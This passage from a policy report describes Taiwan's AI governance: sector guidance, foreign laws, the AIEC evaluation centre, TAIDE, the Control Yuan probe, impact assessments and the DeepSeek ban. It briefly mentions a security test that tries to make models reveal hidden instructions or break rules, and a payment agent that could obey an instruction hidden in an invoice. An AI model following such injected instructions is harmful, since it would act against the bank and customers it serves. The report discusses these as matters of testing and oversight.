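According to Chambers, in May 2026 MODA was discussing the checklist with the agencies it wanted to use it first: the labour, health and education ministries and the Financial Supervisory Commission. Progress varies widely between fields, and most of what has been published is guidance.

- In finance, the commission followed its 2023 principles with guidelines in June 2024 that cover AI systems from purchase to retirement. It added guidance on cyber risks from the most advanced AI models on 13 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Supervisory Commission issued guidance on challenges and recommendations for financial industry* (2026).
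- For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration already registers products, approves clinical trials and monitors safety. The health ministry issued separate guidelines on generative AI for hospitals and clinics on 29 May 2026, as Tseng (2026), in *From principles to practice*, reports.
- In broadcasting, the National Communications Commission advised on 10 June that news programmes should clearly and consistently disclose AI-generated content, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026).
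- For schools, Cho asked the education ministry in May to assess the risks of AI, improve teacher training and strengthen AI literacy.
- The courts have used an AI sentencing system since February 2023. It analyses past judgments and suggests sentences, which judges and citizen judges can consult.
- On personal data, the existing Personal Data Protection Act continues to apply to AI, as MODA stressed in its human-rights assessment. Under the risk framework, sector authorities should check whether developers had a lawful basis for using personal data in training.

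The labour ministry is also preparing guidance on AI in hiring, performance reviews and workplace monitoring. Tseng regards the financial guidelines as a de facto standard of care, because supervisors are likely to refer to them in reviews and audits even though they are not binding. This gives banks a reason to follow the guidelines, but it is less help to a customer who has lost money and wants a right to repayment.

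Before the Act passed, the legal scholar Lin Ching-fu (2025), in *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, criticised Taiwan for lacking both an overall regulatory strategy and sector-specific legislation. The Act partly provides the strategy, but the sector-specific legislation still depends largely on what ministries produce by January 2028.

### The EU, South Korea and Japan

The EU AI Act is the strictest of the three foreign laws as written, but its main high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark students or help to decide on credit. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *歐盟AI法規關鍵條款延後 推遲至2028年生效* (Yeh 葉, 2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and official guidance. Most transparency duties and the rules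 for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, eight days after Taiwan's. The South Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or fines companies. But the duties already apply, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo stresses in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column published by Jeong (정, 2026).

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and most of it took effect that June. The Cabinet Office's outline presents it as an addition to existing criminal and sector laws. The Act relies on guidance, advice and investigations of cases where AI has infringed people's rights.

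| Law | Whom it binds | How it identifies high-risk AI | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's AI Basic Act | The government; companies only through other laws and later sector rules | Each sector authority judges whether a use could cause serious harm | None in the Act |
| EU AI Act | Organisations that supply or use AI, including foreign ones that sell into the EU or whose output people use there | The law lists uses and types of product | Fines |
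| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | The business checks a list of areas, then how serious the effects are; it can ask the science ministry to confirm | Fines, after the grace period |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | The government; businesses must cooperate with its measures | No high-risk category | None |

South Korea uses the term "high-impact" rather than high-risk, and its seriousness test, unlike Taiwan's, considers how far a person really controls the outcome. Lee contrasts a program that corrects spelling in job applications with one that ranks the applicants. Review by a manager who only copies the ranking does not make the second program harmless, and a system with only an "approve" button may even be evidence that human control was a formality. Taiwan's regulators could use this distinction when they decide whether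 a clerk's approval is part of a use or merely a safeguard.

Taiwan's open test has an advantage in the case of the imaginary payment agent, because the commission can classify the agent as high-risk without waiting for parliament to extend a list. The Korean list includes loan screening and similar decisions that affect a person's rights and duties, but paying an invoice does not clearly belong there.

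Korean legislators are already trying to fill such gaps. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that they introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One bill would make companies set the limits of an agent's authority in advance. Another would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.

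The drawback is that a Taiwanese company has to wait for its regulator. A Korean company must already check its products before offering them and have records to prove it, even if it concludes that the law's extra duties do not apply. A Taiwanese bank has no such general duty under the AI Basic Act. If it uses AI to decide on credit for customers in the EU, it could face binding European rules in December 2027, a few weeks before Taiwan's ministries have to finish theirs.

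## How Taiwan tests AI systems and its own language model

In Article 5, parliament told MODA to provide or recommend tools for evaluating AI. The ministry already had a body for this work, the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC), which had opened two years earlier. The center's best-known test measures how well language models understand Taiwan. Concern about this grew after October 2023, when a model from the national research academy answered questions as if it were in China.

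### The evaluation centre

Taiwan's AI evaluation centre opened on 6 December 2023 at a university in the capital, with Meta, Microsoft and the TAIDE team among the guests, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). A committee sets its policy, and a technical group reviews the test items. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, thought the centre covered a wider range of risks than its counterparts abroad.

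MODA's draft evaluation guide of March 2024, produced with help from the Industrial Technology Research Institute and the National Institute of Cyber Security, lists ten properties: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. It gives test procedures for only five of them, and only for language models.

| Property | What the tester does |
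|---|---|
| Accuracy | Checks whether the model uses Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Reliability | Checks whether the model can pick out the keywords of a short text, including one it wrote itself, and cope with wrong or swapped characters |
| Security | Enters text designed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules |
| Privacy | Asks questions that could draw out identity card, telephone or credit card numbers |
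| Fairness | Changes one characteristic in a question, such as sex, religion or occupation, and checks whether the answer stays the same |

Software sends the questions to the product and checks most of the answers. The guide defines accuracy as closeness to the true result, but the accuracy test is narrower than that. A model that uses the Taiwanese word for "software" would pass even if everything it wrote about software were wrong.

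The centre has since added a harder test. It combines Chinese and social studies questions from the last five years of the university entrance examination with questions on "Taiwan values", meaning matters on which Taiwanese society broadly agrees, according to a ministry press release carried by Chiu (邱, 2026) in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*.

By the end of 2025 the centre had tested 90 products and models submitted by companies and 77 open models on its own initiative, MODA told parliament in April 2026. Tang told developers that the centre needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, but she preferred an agreement that would let it test each new version. The centre had tested 163 language models by late July, according to the Central News Agency's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026).

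The September results covered 188 models. Wu (吳, 2026) reports in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places and a model from the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth. Another Taiwanese company, APMIC, says it came first on the values questions and in the top five overall in the May results (Wang, *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*).

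Examination questions have agreed answers, which makes the scores easy to compare. But past exams and their answers are public, so some models may have been trained on them. The values questions are more delicate, because a government body has to decide what Taiwanese society agrees on. Outsiders can judge whether it has done so fairly only if they can see the questions and the scoring.

These scores would be of little use to the financial regulator in assessing the bank's payment agent. A model could score very well in social studies and still obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. The 2024 security test is more relevant, but it examines what a model writes rather than what an agent does with access to a bank account.

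A test result has no legal effect of its own. The 2024 guide is voluntary and covers only the five industries that MODA oversees. It recommends testing high-risk language models and lets companies decide whether to test the rest. A ministry could make a test compulsory in its own field if it has the legal power. MODA has offered ministries the centre's advice and testing services for this purpose. It is also adding test items that concern children.

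### Partners abroad

Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it is hard for Taiwan to join international bodies whose members are governments. It was not among the nine countries and the EU that founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024.

The centre therefore works mainly with laboratories and companies. It has worked with LNE, France's national testing laboratory, to study how well AI understands dialects and proverbs, and the two plan to publish the results together. The centre also planned to try out UL 3115, an AI certification scheme from the American company UL Solutions, in Taiwan during 2026. MODA says it wants to connect with the evaluation systems of bodies including NIST, the US standards institute. These links should help Taiwanese companies meet foreign standards, but they are no substitute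 for taking part when governments compare their tests of the most advanced models.

Taiwan takes part in some intergovernmental work. It belongs to the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, whose members are "economies" rather than states, and joined its first declaration of digital and AI ministers in August 2025. Since February 2023 it has also been an observer at the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and it signed the group's statement on AI and human rights in 2025. The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, went to Washington and met U.S. officials, think tanks and technology companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026).

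### CKIP-Llama and TAIDE

In October 2023 Academia Sinica, the national research academy, released CKIP-Llama-2-7b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted to Traditional Chinese. When users asked who the country's leader was, it named Xi Jinping. It gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's. Academia Sinica withdrew the model within days.

The researchers had used training data from China. The answers were written in Taiwan's traditional characters but described China, so they would have been correct for a user in Beijing. Lee Yuh-jye (李育杰), a researcher at the academy, concluded that Taiwan had to organise its own collection of Traditional Chinese text before it could build its own model.

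The NSTC had already begun work on such a model. In March 2023 officials were planning a "Taiwanese ChatGPT" on the Taiwania 2 supercomputer, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's government officially opens AI Center of Excellence* (2023). The TAIDE project started that April. The council wanted an open model that agencies and companies could adapt, not a competitor to commercial chatbots. It chose five office tasks for the model: translating into English, translating into Chinese, writing articles, writing letters and summarising.

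TAIDE also starts from foreign models. The first public versions, in April 2024, used Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a 2025 version used Google's Gemma 3. Meta and Google had done the initial training, by far the most expensive part, and the TAIDE team trained the models further on Taiwanese text. Hou Yi-hsiu (侯宜秀), then secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation, compared adapting a foreign model to teaching a foreign student who never quite loses the accent.

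The evaluation centre tested TAIDE first, in a pilot that Tang later invited other developers to join. In November 2024 the NSTC reported that the TAIDE version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) came close to Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion on the five tasks and scored far higher on accuracy than Llama 3 with 8 billion. This is a good result for a small model, but the council was assessing its own project on tasks it had chosen. TAIDE was not among the top four in the centre's September 2026 ranking.

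Of the 60 companies that used MODA's shared computing pool in 2024, 22 chose to adapt TAIDE. National Chung Hsing University built an agricultural adviser on it, and other universities used it to make chatbots that speak Taiwanese or Hakka.

Lin gives two reasons for sovereign AI: a model is subject to the law of the country where its servers are located, and it usually reflects the outlook of the country where it was trained. American models now lead a test of Taiwan's language, society and values, which weakens only the second argument. A foreign chatbot's high score doesn't help a hospital keep patient records under Taiwanese law, though the hospital could run a foreign open model on its own machines.

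### The Control Yuan's investigation

The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other agencies, started with the Academia Sinica affair and examined whether the state was doing enough to support Taiwanese language models. In its report, which covers events up to February 2025, it faulted both the Executive Yuan and MODA.

The central finding is that TAIDE had only 58 datasets of training text from the public sector, 13 of them government periodicals. Its team had negotiated for the material one agency at a time. Only two of the 58 were available in full on the government's open data platform: a finance ministry dictionary and a list of tourist sights in Tainan. The platform had more than 50,000 datasets, but most were statistics and lists, which are little use for teaching a model to write.

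Copyright made matters worse, because agencies do not always own the rights to what they publish. The investigators checked the websites of 186 agencies and found only four that had given up copyright in their content. Three belonged to MODA and its subordinate agencies, and the fourth to Yunlin County. The state-funded Central News Agency asked the TAIDE team to pay for its articles, while the private news site ETtoday offered its own for free.

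The two ministries also failed to work together. After a meeting in August 2023, MODA gave the TAIDE team about 1,692 datasets. The team used none of them, the NSTC did not explain why, and MODA did not know what had happened to them. Meanwhile, the project shrank from six full-time engineers to two.

MODA replied that the platform existed to list data for everyone, and that preparing data for one project was not its job. It promised to remind agencies to label their websites more clearly, and pointed to its data innovation bill, which would protect officials who release data. Lin, then deputy minister, conceded that the bill had no penalties for agencies that refuse. The NSTC hoped that the AI Basic Act would lead agencies to write the detailed laws. The NSTC also accepted that competition from foreign models could affect TAIDE, but did not consider those models a threat.

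MODA has since done much of what the investigators wanted. On 24 December 2025, the day after parliament passed the Act, it opened a shared collection of training text, according to its announcement, *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* It also published a standard licence for such text. The collection has grown from 600 million to 6.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), in more than 8,000 datasets, according to Yam News's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). Hou, who had warned the investigators about foreign accents, represented MODA as deputy minister at the anniversary event in December 2026.

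The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of the tokens, more than half, largely from research on subjects such as water quality and climate. A model can learn little from such reports about how people in Taiwan talk. Transcripts from the public Taiwanese-language television channel are probably more useful for that. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as the whole collection contains. The collection is far too small to train a large model from scratch, but it can help to adapt one. SETN reported that 59 people and organisations, including the computer maker ASUS, had applied to use it by August.

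### The three impact assessments

The evaluation centre tests particular models, while MODA and other ministries tried to rank the dangers of AI in general for children, human rights and gender equality. They did this for the impact assessments that parliament requested alongside the Act. They consulted about 30 experts in law, child welfare, gender equality, technology and other fields, and received 38 valid questionnaires from experts and agencies between 27 January and 13 February 2026.

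The respondents scored each of 18 types of risk from 1 to 5 for how likely it was in Taiwan, and again from 1 to 5 for how much harm it would do. MODA multiplied the two scores, so the highest possible result was 25.

| Rank | Children | Human rights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deepfakes used for fraud or sexual blackmail (18.62) | Easier cyberattacks that expose personal data (19.11) |
| 2 | Algorithms that push certain content to children (18.06) | Illegal or harmful AI-generated content (18.96) |
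| 3 | AI-generated content unsuitable for children (17.22) | Deepfakes that imitate a person's face or voice (18.60) |

Deepfakes also ranked in the top three for gender, according to the Central News Agency. Their high rank in all three assessments is better evidence of concern than their exact place in any one of them, because a gap like that between 18.96 and 18.60 means very little with 38 questionnaires.

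Multiplying likelihood by severity also gives an almost certain but trivial harm (5 × 1) the same result as a very unlikely but disastrous one (1 × 5), though a government might want to prepare for them quite differently. The written analysis is not always reliable either. In the human-rights assessment, MODA describes manipulation and deception by AI as one of the few risks that experts considered more harmful than likely, but the scores in its own table are 4.14 for likelihood and 3.67 for harm.

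MODA acknowledges that the scores reflect what a group of experts believed at one moment, and that it had no time to consult the people affected, such as children and their carers. This may have affected the ranking. The experts ranked children's over-reliance on chatbots seventh, but the children's assessment also cites a 2025 Child Welfare League Foundation survey of distressed teenagers who had looked for help. It found that 46.5% tended to confide in generative AI, while 41.1% turned to school counsellors and 30.4% to mental health professionals. Experts can identify risks that the public has not yet noticed, but the survey is better evidence of what teenagers already do.

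MODA is considering a permanent system of regular assessments, according to MODA's *AI Impact Assessment*, and wants to involve more of the people affected.

### The alignment assemblies

In 2023 MODA joined the American non-profit Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public discuss how AI should behave. The largest in Taiwan took place online on 23 March 2024 and dealt with AI and information integrity, including deepfake fraud.

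The ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen telephone numbers and selected participants from those who volunteered, so that the group resembled the population. The 447 participants discussed proposals in groups of about ten on a Stanford University platform that managed speaking turns, and they answered questions before and after the discussions. Tang described the group to AI companies as a microcosm of the population and presented its conclusions as a guide to the commitments people wanted from the companies.

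Random invitations reach people who would never attend a ministry hearing, although those who agree to spend a Saturday discussing AI are probably more interested in it than the general public. The before-and-after design shows how opinions change once people have heard the arguments, which a questionnaire cannot do. It suits questions such as who should pay when a platform carries a fraudulent advertisement. It works less well for estimating how likely an AI system is to deceive its users, because participants would depend on what experts told them.

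Participants supported holding platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements, and that July parliament passed an anti-fraud statute that requires large platforms to verify advertisers' identities and publish reports on what they do about fraud. MODA fined Meta NT$18.5 million in four cases under the statute in 2025. The number of high-risk investment advertisements that MODA's scans found fell from a weekly peak of 77,484 to an average of 237, though these figures cannot separate the effect of the law from that of fraudsters moving elsewhere. Unlike the AI Basic Act, the statute imposes enforceable duties on companies.

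### The DeepSeek ban

The government has also restricted an AI product without using the AI Basic Act. On 3 February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the cabinet banned government agencies from using DeepSeek's services because it worried that official information would reach China. It based the ban on cybersecurity rules it had issued in 2019, which restrict products that endanger national security. The ban does not apply to private users.

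Published tests followed in November 2025, when the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, reported on DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots. It found that the apps collected too much personal data and that the models gave answers in line with Beijing's position on Taiwan. The finding on data collection supports the reason for the ban, while the finding on the models' answers is closer to what the evaluation centre measures with its values questions.

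Since 1 December 2025, Article 11 of the amended Cyber Security Management Act has given such bans a firmer legal basis. Agencies may not download, install or use products that endanger national cybersecurity, including information and communications products of Chinese brands. The ban also covers the devices they issue for work. Agencies can send MODA evidence about a suspicious product, and MODA consults other agencies and shares the conclusion. Article 27 also lets sector authorities impose restrictions on certain organisations outside the government.

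This process is much quicker than the risk framework, in which a ministry examines each use of AI separately. But a rule based on a product's origin can miss differences in how people use it. For example, the Control Yuan investigated a complaint that Taiwan's weather agency and air force were using Pangu, a weather model from the Chinese company Huawei. The weather agency had installed the open-source model on its internal network for research, with no connection to Huawei's servers. Neither organisation used it for routine forecasts, and the investigators found too little evidence to fault them.
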